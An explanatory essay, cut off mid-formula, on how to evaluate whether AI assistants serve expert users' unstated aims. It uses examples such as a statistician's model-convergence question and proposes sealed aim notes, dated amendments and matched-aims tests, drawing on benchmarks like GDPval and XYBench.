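# Measuring how well AI assistants serve the unstated aims of expert users

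## How a correct answer can miss what an expert wanted

Evaluations of AI assistants set them tasks and usually score whether each answer is right. It is harder to score whether an answer was useful to the person who asked, because often only that person knows what it was for. This is most difficult with expert users, who ask short technical questions for purposes that an outsider would struggle to guess.

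### A statistician's question

Suppose a statistician is analyzing reaction times from a psychology experiment. Every participant responded to many items, so the observations are not independent, and the statistician uses a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the effects under study while letting participants and items differ (these differences are called random effects). The software uses an optimizer to search for the parameter values that make the data most probable, and the model has converged once the search settles on values that pass the software's checks. This model fails the checks, and the software displays a warning. The statistician asks an AI assistant how to make the model converge. The assistant names another optimizer and supplies the line of code that switches to it, and the warning disappears after the switch.

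The reply is correct. *Troubleshoot common issues*, a set of university course notes from uoepsy, lists changing the optimizer as the first remedy, ahead of simplifying the random effects. But the statistician needed to know whether the data can support the model at all. The reply doesn't address this, and it also removes the warning, which was evidence on that question.

Researchers disagree about how well convergence indicates that a model suits its data. Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, argue that failure to converge typically means the model is too complex for the data, but that a model that converges can be too complex as well. They reanalysed an experiment with 56 participants and 32 items, using a model with 72 parameters for the random effects alone. It converged after 39,004 iterations, on estimates that looked reasonable. Yet the eight kinds of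 variation between participants amounted to only four, and the eight between items to five, and Bates and colleagues eventually kept three of the sixteen. Their conclusions about the experimental conditions stayed the same throughout. A statistician who cared only about those conditions might therefore have lost little by taking the assistant's fix, while one who wanted to study how participants differ could have gone badly wrong.

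Advising a researcher to simplify a model that fails to converge is not safe either. Eager and Roy (2017), in *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible*, simulated data in which every random effect in the model really existed. When the data were moderately or severely unbalanced, with far more observations in some conditions than in others, the models still often failed to converge. A researcher who took the failure as a sign that the model was too complex would have removed real effects.

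An answer quite close to the assistant's could have helped the statistician. lme4 is a widely used package for these models, and its help page, *troubleshooting*, treats switching optimizers as a diagnosis. If the results agree, there is probably no real problem. If the optimizers fit the data about equally well but give different estimates, the data may not determine the parameters. The manual page on RDocumentation recommends running every available optimizer as the gold standard for this check. A better reply would give the same command and add a few sentences on how to interpret the results.

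### Correctness and fit

The *request* is the words and files the user gives the assistant, here the question about convergence. The *aim* is what the user wants the answer for, whether or not the request mentions it. Here, the aim is to decide whether these data can support this model. *Correctness* is whether an answer is true, or works, as a response to the request as written. *Fit* is how well the answer serves the user's aim. A *misread aim* is a correct answer with poor fit.

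| | Good fit | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Tells the statistician to run several optimizers and explains what agreement or disagreement between them would mean | Names another optimizer; the warning disappears (a misread aim) |
| **Incorrect** | Misspells the command for switching optimizers, but explains how to check whether the data support the model | Names an optimizer that the package does not have |

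An answer key for the request can be used to check whether a reply is correct (the rows of this table), but not whether it fits what the expert wanted (the columns). A statistician can correct a misspelt command in seconds, so they might well prefer a reply in the lower left cell, which contains an error but fits their aim, to a correct one that missed the point. Fit also comes in degrees, so sorting replies into two columns requires a cutoff that the table doesn't show.

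Statistical consultants met this problem long before AI assistants did. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, defined an error of the third kind as "giving the right answer to the wrong problem" (the first two kinds are false positives and false negatives in a statistical test). In one case, an engineer brought a consultant a list of particle sizes, explained that the method could not detect particles below a certain diameter, and asked how to estimate the mean and variance. The busy consultant handed over a reprint on truncated normal distributions, which apply when the lower end of a sample is missing. But the listed sizes were cut-offs fixed by the timing of the measurements, and the real data were the percentages of particles above each size. The engineer discovered the mistake only because a calculated value fell far outside the reprint's table.

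A recent definition makes the gap between request and aim exact. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, use the example of a bank's chatbot. A customer asks it to pay the rent, expecting a credit card payment at the end of the month; the chatbot pays at once from the checking account and sets off overdraft fees. Write S for the goals that the customer stated, G* for the customer's true goals, and R(π) for everything that is true after the assistant carries out a plan π. Under a definition that Sikes and Sreedharan take from earlier work, the stated goals are misaligned with the true ones if there is some plan π for which

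S ⊆ R(π) but G* ⊄ R(π),

that is, a plan that achieves everything in the request and still leaves some part of the aim undone. For the statistician, S is "the model converges", and switching optimizers is such a plan. Note that the definition concerns the request. The statistician's question would count as misaligned even if the assistant happened to give the better reply, because the poor one was available. The definition also treats the true goals as a finite list of facts, which suits a rent payment better than it suits much expert work.

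### What the user leaves out

People leave some things out of a request only to save effort. The statistician could have added "and tell me if the data are too thin for this", but did not bother. No request can include everything. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* illustrates this with an exchange from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, is told that there is, cannot find it, and learns that it is in the cells of the eggplant. Nobody would think to rule that out beforehand. One clarifying question is usually enough to fill this sort of omission.

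Experts also leave things out because they cannot put them into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and called such knowledge tacit, in the lecture *The Structure of Tacit-Knowing* (Polanyi, 1964) and again near the start of *The Tacit Dimension*. People can recognise a face among thousands without being able to say how. Cyclists keep their balance without knowing that a rider who tilts must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of tilt. This principle is a correct answer to a learner who asks "how do I stay upright?", but a very poor fit, because knowing it does not help them ride.

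Polanyi also drew on a 1949 experiment in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon showed signs of expecting a shock when they saw those syllables, but could not identify them when asked. If expert judgment works at all like this, an expert may reliably tell a useful answer from a useless one without being able to state the criterion. This extrapolates from syllables to professional work, but it is a reason for evaluators to show experts actual answers as well as ask them what they want.

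A *tacit aim* is the part of an aim that the user has not stated, whether or not they could state it in full. The boundary between what they could and could not state is not fixed. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, studied physicists in the West who took about twenty years to repeat a Moscow group's measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings after it is set vibrating. A Glasgow group finally succeeded in 1999, with a Moscow physicist working beside them. Collins distinguishes knowledge that people have not passed on, out of secrecy or for lack of space in a journal, from several kinds that stay hidden even when everyone is willing to share. In one of these, "mismatched salience", the person who knows could put each detail into words but does not realise that the other needs it, and the other does not know what to ask.

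Librarians found a partial solution. Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) describes four levels through which a need passes: a vague dissatisfaction, a conscious but rambling description, a formal statement, and a question the inquirer has recast to suit what the library can deliver. The librarian hears only the last and has to work backwards from it. From interviews with librarians who served specialists, Taylor concluded that inquirers often cannot define what they want but can discuss why they need it.

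### Why experts are a special case

Experts compress their aims into narrow questions. By the time the statistician asks about convergence, they have turned a doubt about the data into a question about software, much as at Taylor's last level. A precise question can therefore be a worse guide to the aim than a rambling one. Taylor reports that a request for a copy of *Aviation Week* grew into a broad company proposal on commercial aviation.

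Experts also rely on the conventions of their field and seldom mention them. In psycholinguistics, influential advice since 2013 has been to include every random effect that the experiment's design allows. A statistician who follows that rule will not want to be told to drop half the random effects without an argument for doing so, while a colleague from another field who typed the same request might expect exactly that advice.

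Most people who ask how to make a model converge probably want to get rid of the warning, and an assistant that learns from the majority's preferences will learn to give answers that remove it. The statistician is an *atypical user*, someone whose preferences over answers differ from those of most users in the data.

Finally, an expert can often repair a poor answer. The statistician may notice that the new estimates look odd and run the proper checks without telling the assistant. The conversation then looks like a success, but the lost time still counts towards the user's regret, meaning the value that a user loses by getting this answer instead of the best one in a stated comparison set. Experts can't always repair an answer, though, especially one that draws on someone else's specialty. Another of Kimball's researchers telephoned a statistician friend to ask how to compare two correlation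 coefficients, got a method that was wrong for the data, and later thanked the friend for it.

### Whose mistake it is

In that case Kimball blamed both parties. The researcher had not explained that the two correlations shared a variable, and the friend, who disliked long telephone calls, had not asked. Clients hold back because they think the consultant is weak in their subject, have not worked out their own ideas, or know a little statistics and trust themselves to frame the question. Requests to AI assistants have the same gaps. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that 26.95% of the breakdowns it identified between programmers and coding agents involved a misreading of the programmer's intent. In 44.10% of those, the request itself had a consequential gap.

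Assistants are also partly responsible for these misses. *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,115 requests in which the user has settled on an unsuitable method and asks for help with it rather than with the underlying problem. Across five models and four sources of requests, 57–91% of replies contained a solution to the request as stated, and 33–71% contained one to the underlying problem. On questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, human answers mentioned a solution to the underlying problem about as often as the models' replies did, but made it their main point in over half of cases, compared with 35–41% for the models.

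Yerukola and colleagues also tested the models after telling them what the user wanted. The replies improved, but most models still fell short of the human answers, so a clearer request would not have fully solved the problem. None of the five models is among the strongest available in December 2026. The users in *XYBench* are also non-experts with a misconception, whereas the statistician had no misconception and was asking a sensible question about trying another optimizer.

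An evaluator therefore has to judge how well a reply fits the expert's aim separately from whether the assistant is at fault. The optimizer reply fits poorly no matter who caused the mismatch, but whether it counts against the assistant depends on what the assistant could have inferred or asked.

### Tools for judging answers

In a *pairwise comparison*, a judge sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. For example, the statistician compares the bare optimizer reply with the one that explains the check, and prefers the second. The judge doesn't have to give a reason, so the method suits tacit aims.

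The *Bradley–Terry model* turns many such choices into one quality score per assistant. If assistants A and B have scores a and b, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Suppose experts prefer A to B in 75 of 100 comparisons. The odds are 3 to 1, and the gap between their scores, a − b, is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If B leads C by the same gap, the model predicts that A will beat C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. The scores can be the same whether every expert leans towards A or three quarters always choose A and the rest always choose B.

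A *rubric* is a list of criteria, each with a condition for passing. One example, from *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), is the criterion that an agent "verified backup status before deletion". The agent passes only if it checks the backup service before deleting any file. For the statistician, a criterion might be that the answer explains how to tell whether the data determine the estimates. Rubrics show the reasons for a grade, but they can include only the criteria that someone managed to write down.

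A *model judge* is a language model that grades answers in place of a person. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter used one to read the record of an agent's actions and mark each rubric criterion as passed or failed. A judge that sees only the request can misread the expert's aim just as the assistant did. Yerukola and colleagues got unreliable results when they asked a model directly whether a reply had identified the user's misconception, and better results when the model first split the reply into separate suggestions and labelled each one.

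*Cohen's kappa* measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which they agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance; two annotators who checked a sample of the *XYBench* data reached 0.764. Say two statisticians sort 100 answers into good and poor fit and agree on 92. If each calls half of them good, chance alone would give agreement on 50, and kappa is 0.84. If each calls 94 of them good, chance would give about 89, and the same 92 agreements yield a kappa of only 0.29. Tang and colleagues reported plain percentage agreement for this reason, as some of their categories were far more common than others. Plain agreement has the opposite weakness: where misread aims are rare, two judges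 who call nearly everything good will agree almost all the time, even if they never pick out the same bad answer.

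## Recording what the expert wants before an answer is shown

To grade how well an answer fits an expert's aim, an evaluator needs a record of that aim. The request is a poor record, and people differ in how much they leave out of it. In *OnGoal* (2025), a study of a tool for tracking goals in conversations with a language model, some participants put every goal in the first message, some introduced a few at a time, and some never stated any and just asked for changes to each reply. If evaluators wait until experts have seen the answer to ask what they wanted, the answer may influence what they say.

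### The sealed aim note

The expert brings a live problem, one they are working on and have not yet solved. They write the request as they usually would, with the usual files. Before any reply appears, they write a short note that answers three questions:

1. What is the answer for?
2. What would make it useless?
3. What will you do next once you have it?

The evaluator stores the note with the date and time. The assistant never receives it, and the expert cannot edit it afterwards.

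Suppose a dietitian asks for a list of low-fibre breakfasts for a patient with Crohn's disease. The dietitian's note says that the list is for a handout the patient will take home tomorrow, and that it would be useless if the breakfasts needed cooking, because the patient comes home exhausted from night shifts. It adds that the dietitian will next cut the list to one page and go through it with the patient. Twelve sound recipes would answer the request correctly but wouldn't meet the needs described in the note. The note can be short. The statistician with the convergence warning could have written little more than "to decide whether these data can support this model".

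The expert writes the request before recording the aim behind it, because someone who has just spelled out an aim would probably put more of it into the request. The evaluation would then test the assistant on easier requests than the expert normally sends. Experts who do many tasks will learn that they have to record their aim afterward, so the evaluator should check whether their requests get longer over time.

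Asking the expert what the answer is for draws on Taylor's finding that people can often discuss why they need something. Asking what would make the answer useless brings out constraints that seem too obvious to mention, like the night shifts. Recording the expert's next step gives the evaluator something to check later, such as whether the dietitian hands out the list.

The annotators for *RubricBench* (2026) wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing any candidate answers, "to prevent post-hoc bias". They included requirements that the instruction only implied, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for the elderly. But they worked from the instruction alone, so they could record only what a careful outsider would infer, which would not include the night shifts.

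### Interviews, thinking aloud and finished work

*Cognitive task analysis* is a family of methods for drawing out what experts know about how they do a job. The methods include observation, thinking aloud, interviews with cues to aid recall, and reviews of critical incidents (*A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques*). Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, used interviews to improve the teaching of an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. Six trauma surgeons separately described its goal, the equipment, the reasons for and against operating, the steps, the conditions behind each decision and the standard for success. Each surgeon corrected a write-up of their own interview, and all six then reviewed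 a merged version. Trainees who learned from the result averaged 17.75 out of 19 on a checklist, against 15.14 for trainees who took the usual course. One of the six surgeons taught the first group, so the teacher may account for some of the difference.

Interviews can also start from a single past event. In Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*, which he and two colleagues developed with fire commanders in 1988, an interviewer uses probing questions to take an expert back through a real, non-routine incident. Because the expert already knows how the incident ended, they may describe an aim that makes sense only in hindsight. An interview about past work also cannot supply the aim behind a particular request, which an evaluator needs. But it can help the evaluator prepare. For example, an evaluator who has asked a few dietitians about handouts that failed will know to ask about cooking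 time and reading level.

Thinking aloud avoids hindsight because the expert talks while composing the request. However, it captures only the thoughts the expert puts into words, and talking about the purpose may change the request. The sealed note is written after the request to avoid that second problem.

The expert's own finished work can also serve as the reference. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a language model drafted criteria from each task and an expert's reference answer. Experts then developed these into checkpoints, usually 15 to 40 per task, and marked each as essential, important or optional. Finished work can embody standards that the expert never put into words, but it shows only one way of meeting the aim. A grader who has the dietitian's handout cannot tell whether it needed to be short or just happened to be, and may mark down a good answer that meets the aim in another way.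 This method also doesn't work for a live problem, because the expert hasn't finished the work yet.

Comments on drafts contain some of the same information. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes a method that learns criteria from the comments experts write on real work. For research proposals, the method started with five criteria and broadened them through refinement. The criterion on methodological detail, for instance, came to cover whether the proposed method was feasible and matched the research questions.

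### What experts leave out

Experts leave out a great deal even when they are trying to be complete. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), three surgeons taught the same neck operation on video, and researchers compared what they said with a 46-item list compiled with three other surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In later interviews they described 44% of the list unprompted and 66% with prompting. The sealed note includes specific questions because prompting helps. Even with prompting, however, the surgeons left out about a third of the list, and the list could not include anything that every surgeon had forgotten.

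Yeung, McMillan and colleagues found similar gaps for basic surgical skills. Only 30–48% of the steps identified for each skill were common to all three surgeons, and individual surgeons omitted 27–40% of the steps on average.

These figures describe routines that years of practice have made automatic, so a dietitian may find it easier to recall why they want a handout for tomorrow. But the surgeons were especially bad at reporting their decisions, and a grader most needs to know what would make the expert choose one answer over another.

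### Nine experts and their stated criteria

If experts could state their criteria in full, a model given those criteria should score more like them. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, using business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. Nine experts, three in language technology and six from the IT industry, had scored 438 test proposals on six dimensions, such as technical validity and market size. They also filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria for each dimension and their reasoning on a few examples.

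Lin and colleagues tested how well LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, could reproduce each expert's scores without examples, with a few examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning (further training) on the expert's scores. They also tried AlphaEdit, a method that makes targeted changes to a model's internal weights. They edited the model using the expert's background alone, then the background and stated criteria, then the background, criteria and reasoning. The table gives the percentage of scores that matched the expert's exactly. The last two columns give the change, in percentage points, from editing with background alone.

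| Expert | No examples | A few examples | Fine-tuned | Edited, background only | With criteria | With criteria and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8 | 41.8 | 34.2 | 33.8 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| B | 23.2 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 31.9 | −2.9 | −5.8 |
| C | 2.3 | 10.9 | 29.1 | 23.3 | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| D | 9.4 | 30.4 | 45.9 | 20.3 | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| E | 17.5 | 22.8 | 21.5 | 22.8 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| F | 15.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 28.2 | −0.8 | −3.2 |
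| G | 15.0 | 19.1 | 31.0 | 31.7 | −13.3 | −10.0 |
| H | 14.4 | 30.3 | 32.8 | 34.4 | −3.3 | −7.8 |
| I | 14.3 | 22.5 | 33.7 | 38.6 | −4.3 | −12.9 |

Without examples, exact matches ranged from about 2% to 34%. Adding the stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts. Lin and colleagues suggest that expert judgment is partly tacit and that written criteria therefore leave out much of what determines a score.

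The model's weakness could also explain its low agreement with the experts. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), which uses data from the same shared task, reports that five of the dimensions are scored on four-level scales and the other on a five-level scale. Random guessing would therefore match an expert 20–25% of the time. Without examples, LLaMA matched only 17.9% of scores overall. It missed by two points or more in 54.3% of cases, while random guessing on a four-level scale would miss by that much at most half the time. The model seems to have been using the scales wrongly, which has nothing to do with tacit knowledge.

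Hirota and colleagues also tested models of up to 235 billion parameters, about thirty times the size of LLaMA-3.1-8B. Given only the shared rubric, the models' agreement with the experts stayed near zero on many dimensions. Examples of an expert's own past scores generally helped more than examples from other experts, and the advantage grew in the larger models. So the experts' scores contained a pattern that the rubric lacked, and stronger models picked it up better. This is compatible with the experts having tacit criteria, but all the experts shared one rubric, and neither study gave a strong model an expert's own written criteria, which would be the obvious way to test this.

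The editing method could also explain the result. Researchers mostly use model editing to insert facts, but Lin and colleagues used it to insert a style of judgment. They measured the effect of adding criteria only through AlphaEdit, so the longer text may just have made the edits worse.

The drops are also small. The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 40 to 125 scores per expert. At those sizes, six of the seven drops would be one to three scores each, and expert G's would be eight. Accuracy fell for seven experts, rose for one and stayed the same for one. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur about 7% of the time.

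The most important choice in designing a note is when the expert writes it. The experts filled in the questionnaire after they had scored the proposals, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the written criteria may be after-the-fact rationalizations. When the experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. The reported percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so this sample may have been tiny. Writing the note before the answer is shown removes the timing problem, though the expert may still be unable to put everything they want into words.

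Overall, I would put more weight on the surgeons than on LLaMA as evidence that experts cannot fully state what they know.

An answer can satisfy every line of an expert's note and still disappoint the expert, so evaluators should not treat the note as a complete rubric.

### Criteria that form during grading

Experts form some of their criteria only after they see an answer. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine industry practitioners use a tool for building automatic graders, mostly on a task of extracting entity names from 100 tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading.

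The criteria drifted in two ways. Practitioners added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted old criteria to suit what the model produced. Two practitioners first failed any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before looking at outputs, and they doubt that more time would have settled them.

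Most of these practitioners graded a task the researchers had supplied, and they had no use for the extracted names. A dietitian with a patient coming in tomorrow has a firmer basis for a standard, so drift may be weaker among task owners, the experts who are working on their own problem, but it would not disappear. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024), five dietitians and five mathematics teachers wrote criteria for three scenarios, first from the prompt alone and then after reading three model outputs. They produced about as many criteria the second time as the first.

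Some of the criteria that experts wrote after seeing outputs filled gaps. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an output recommended them. The dietitian already had the professional knowledge behind that standard, and the output only showed that the standard needed stating. In other criteria, experts copied features of the outputs. After reading an output that opened with a verdict on a product, a dietitian wrote that an answer should say "right away" whether the product was an ideal choice. The experts wrote no criteria about visual formatting before seeing outputs, but afterwards they wrote an average of 1.4 each in nutrition and 1.8 in mathematics.

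The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied on surface features such as length and the number of references, and merged several criteria into a few overall impressions. Their judgments also drifted between rounds.

Some tool builders accept that users' criteria drift. *RubricCraft* (2026) describes a method that derives criteria from the points on which several attempts at a task differ, without needing a user's grades. Those differences can reveal choices the expert never thought to mention, but not which choice serves the expert's aim. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) notes that several other tools still require users to specify their criteria at the start. An evaluator can collect criteria both before and after showing an answer, provided they record which came when.

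### Aims that change during a conversation

Aims can also change for good reasons while the expert is working. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of change. A user looking for a restaurant in New York may reveal a detail ("I am vegan"), revise one (Brooklyn instead of New York), or switch to a new task (booking a table). Only revisions and switches change the underlying aim.

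To test models on such changes, Tack and colleagues took problems with known answers and worked backwards to write conversations that lead to them. The last turn restores the original problem, so the original answer key still works. Earlier turns withhold details (reveals), give values that the user later corrects (revisions), or pose a related task first (switches). With two changes of each kind, GPT 5.5's score fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics, from 80% to 71% on database queries, from 65% to 57% on search and from 86% to 80% on software problems. Switches lowered mathematics accuracy the most, to 87.5% with two switches alone, compared with 96.0% for two reveals and 97.0% for two revisions.

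Forgetting explains part of the loss. On database queries with task switches, restating the user's full current intent at every turn raised GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the whole problem came in one message. Three other models scored zero on the software problems, but Tack and colleagues report that several agents used up their allowance of tool calls, so those zeros are weak evidence about what the models understood.

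The scripted conversations made one change per turn and were graded only at the end. A real expert may revise one thing while switching to another, and their final aim can't be known in advance. A grader who has only the first note would mark an assistant down for following the expert's new instructions, while one who has only the final aim would mark down earlier answers for missing something the expert did not yet want.

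### A rule for dated amendments

The evaluator can keep the original note fixed and let the expert add dated entries. In each entry, the expert records what they now want, what prompted the change, and which answers they had seen by then. The evaluator then asks whether the reason for the entry would still hold if the expert had never seen the answer. This proposal draws on the findings above, but it still needs to be tested itself.

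| New entry | What prompted it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking is fine after all | The patient calls to say that the night shifts have ended | Changed aim: applies to requests sent from that date on |
| The handout must be in Spanish | The dietitian forgot to write this down; the patient's file confirms it | Late disclosure: applies to earlier answers too, but in a separate score |
| The list should open with a verdict on the patient's current breakfast | The dietitian liked an answer that did this | Possible rationalization: does not count for or against that answer |

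The last kind of entry may still express a real tacit aim. To find out, the evaluator can show the dietitian new pairs of answers, some with an opening verdict and some without, and check whether the preference holds. The dietitian should also say which line of the original note the verdict serves. If the preference disappears, the entry was probably a rationalization. If it holds but serves nothing in the note, it may be a general taste in layout.

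Evaluators should report the score against the original notes alongside any score that includes later entries. Suppose 28 of 40 answers fit the original notes, and 35 fit once late disclosures and new criteria count. Reporting both scores lets readers see that the seven extra successes depend on standards nobody had recorded when the answers arrived.

An answer can also change the aim for the better. Suppose the assistant points out that one of the patient's medicines interacts with grapefruit, and the dietitian confirms it. That is a reason to avoid grapefruit whether or not the assistant mentioned it, so it should be recorded as a changed aim, and later lists should leave grapefruit out. The evaluator should also credit the answer that raised the interaction, because the original note doesn't include it.

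## Building test tasks in which the aim can be missed

Recording the expert's aim is useful only if the assistant could have missed it. When a request spells out everything the expert wants, any answer that follows the request will also fit that aim, so a grader who has checked correctness learns nothing more by checking fit. Evaluation designers still have a good reason to write such requests, because outsiders can grade the answers.

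### GDPval: professional work with everything spelled out

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and industrial engineers. The researchers chose the occupations with the highest total earnings that consist mainly of computer work, from each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

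Graders, who are other members of the same occupation, read the request and the files, then rank two or more products without being told which came from a person. One comparison takes over an hour. The blinding is imperfect, since Grok occasionally named itself in its work. In the first results, on 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public, graders judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's products to be at least as good as the professional's, the highest share for any model tested.

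OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored a pair of verdicts as 1 if they matched, 0 if they were opposite and 0.5 if only one was a tie. Human graders averaged 71% agreement with each other, and the automated grader averaged 66% with the humans. Random verdicts would average 50%, so these figures are only 21 and 16 points above chance. The automated grader agreed less with the humans about work from strong OpenAI models. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the automated grader could not judge them reliably.

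None of these graders is the task owner, and they have only the request and the files to go on. That matters little here because the requests omit so little. The graders rated 89% of the tasks as well specified and 8% as underspecified. Reviewers had checked each task five times on average, and one of them had to confirm that another member of the occupation could complete it with the context provided. Under that rule, a reviewer would have sent back the statistician's question about convergence and asked for a sentence on what the model was for. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people, and they list the precise requests among the benchmark's limitations.

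One experiment made the requests less explicit by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. The cuts removed details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders found GPT-5's work worse on the shorter prompts, and the model especially struggled to work out the context. However, the cuts mostly removed instructions and left the purpose of the work in place. If a prompt doesn't name the right spreadsheet tab, for example, every user who sends it still wants the same tab, and a model can find it by searching the files thoroughly. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how models handle missing details than of whether they misread users' aims.

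Scores on the full prompts have since risen considerably. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, a 2026 launch page, lists wins or ties on 84.9% of tasks for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. The result tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a later model, do not include GDPval. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compares models in pairs on the public tasks and publishes Elo ratings, which are similar to Bradley–Terry scores. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866. These ratings cannot be converted into OpenAI's percentages. Artificial Analysis (2026) also re-anchored the scale in September, so older ratings cannot be compared with newer ones.

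### Requirements the user never states

A test designer can instead leave a requirement out of the request and put evidence of it where a careful assistant would look. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter did this in 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. In one of them, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods, one earbud each, to listen to a podcast. Besides the obvious step of connecting the AirPods, the agent must switch on mono audio, because in stereo each listener would hear only one channel. It must also centre the phone's balance, which is set well to the right, and make sure that the podcast is still playing, because changing the audio setting pauses it. The agent can discover all of this from the phone, but it cannot ask the user anything.

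Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested 16 models. The best, GPT-5.2-pro, met every criterion in 48.3% of scenarios and met 72.7% of the criteria on average. GPT-5 met every criterion in 44.9% of scenarios, but its successor, GPT-5.1, did so in only 20.5%. In one recurring failure, agents acted at once without looking for context such as calendar conflicts or existing accessibility settings.

The 48.3% does not measure how often assistants miss hidden requirements in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. Several of the models used in that filter also appear in the final ranking. Two experts also checked that each requirement reflected shared expectations, not just the author's own habits. This keeps the test fair but removes requirements specific to atypical users. For example, a user whose audio balance is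 set far to the right may hear poorly in one ear. An agent that centres the balance and leaves it there passes the rubric, though that user would probably not want this.

Individual habits matter more in *π-BENCH* (2026), which contains 100 tasks for five invented users: a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. Each user brings 20 tasks in sequence, and the agent can find some requirements only in earlier sessions or files, such as a naming convention the user chose several tasks earlier. The tasks contain 524 hidden requirements in total. A language model plays the user, answers the agent's questions and eventually supplies any requirement the agent has neither met nor asked about.

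The agent gets two scores. If a task has N hidden requirements, and the agent meets C of them unprompted and asks a focused question about another A, then

proactivity = (C + A) / N.

Completeness is the share of items on a separate checklist that the finished work satisfies. Suppose the law trainee's request has five hidden requirements. The agent meets two, asks about one and waits to be told the other two. Its proactivity is 60%, but its completeness could still be 100%, because by the end it has been told everything.

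GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity score, 67.0%, and scored 65.6% on completeness. Kimi K2.5 had a similar completeness score, 61.6%, but its proactivity was only 43.1%, so its users had to specify much more themselves. On legal handoffs, the nine models averaged 84.1% for completeness and 38.1% for proactivity. They drafted the documents well but often failed to raise missing materials or follow-up actions. A benchmark that graded only the finished work would have counted those conversations as successes. GPT-5.4 also played the simulated user and did part of the grading, which may have helped its scores, although expert audits disagreed with fewer than 4% of the judgments. Stronger models have come out since both benchmarks appeared.

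### One request, two experts

Each task in these benchmarks has one right reading, so an assistant can do fairly well by learning what people usually want. That strategy fails in a matched-aims test, where two experts send the same request for different purposes and the best answer for one is a poor answer for the other.

Suppose two statisticians each write, "My mixed-effects model won't converge. How do I fix it?" The first wants to know whether the experimental conditions differ. The second is studying how participants differ from one another. Each has a project folder with the data, the code and an analysis plan. The evaluator takes the two aims from sealed notes like those described earlier, and each statistician scores the possible answers from 0 to 10 for fit. The scores here are invented:

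| Answer | First statistician | Second statistician | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: try other optimizers and check that the condition effects agree | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Y: find out how many of the random effects the data can support | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Z: a long answer that covers both | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| X to the first, Y to the second | 9 | 9 | 9 |

An assistant that ignores the folders has no way of telling the statisticians apart. If it always gives X, it averages 6. If it gives X with probability p and Y the rest of the time, it still averages 6, whatever p is, because each gain for one statistician is a loss for the other. Its best option is Z, at 7. In general, if u₁(x) and u₂(x) are the two experts' scores for an answer x, an assistant that ignores context can average at most

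max over x of [u₁(x) + u₂(x)] / 2,

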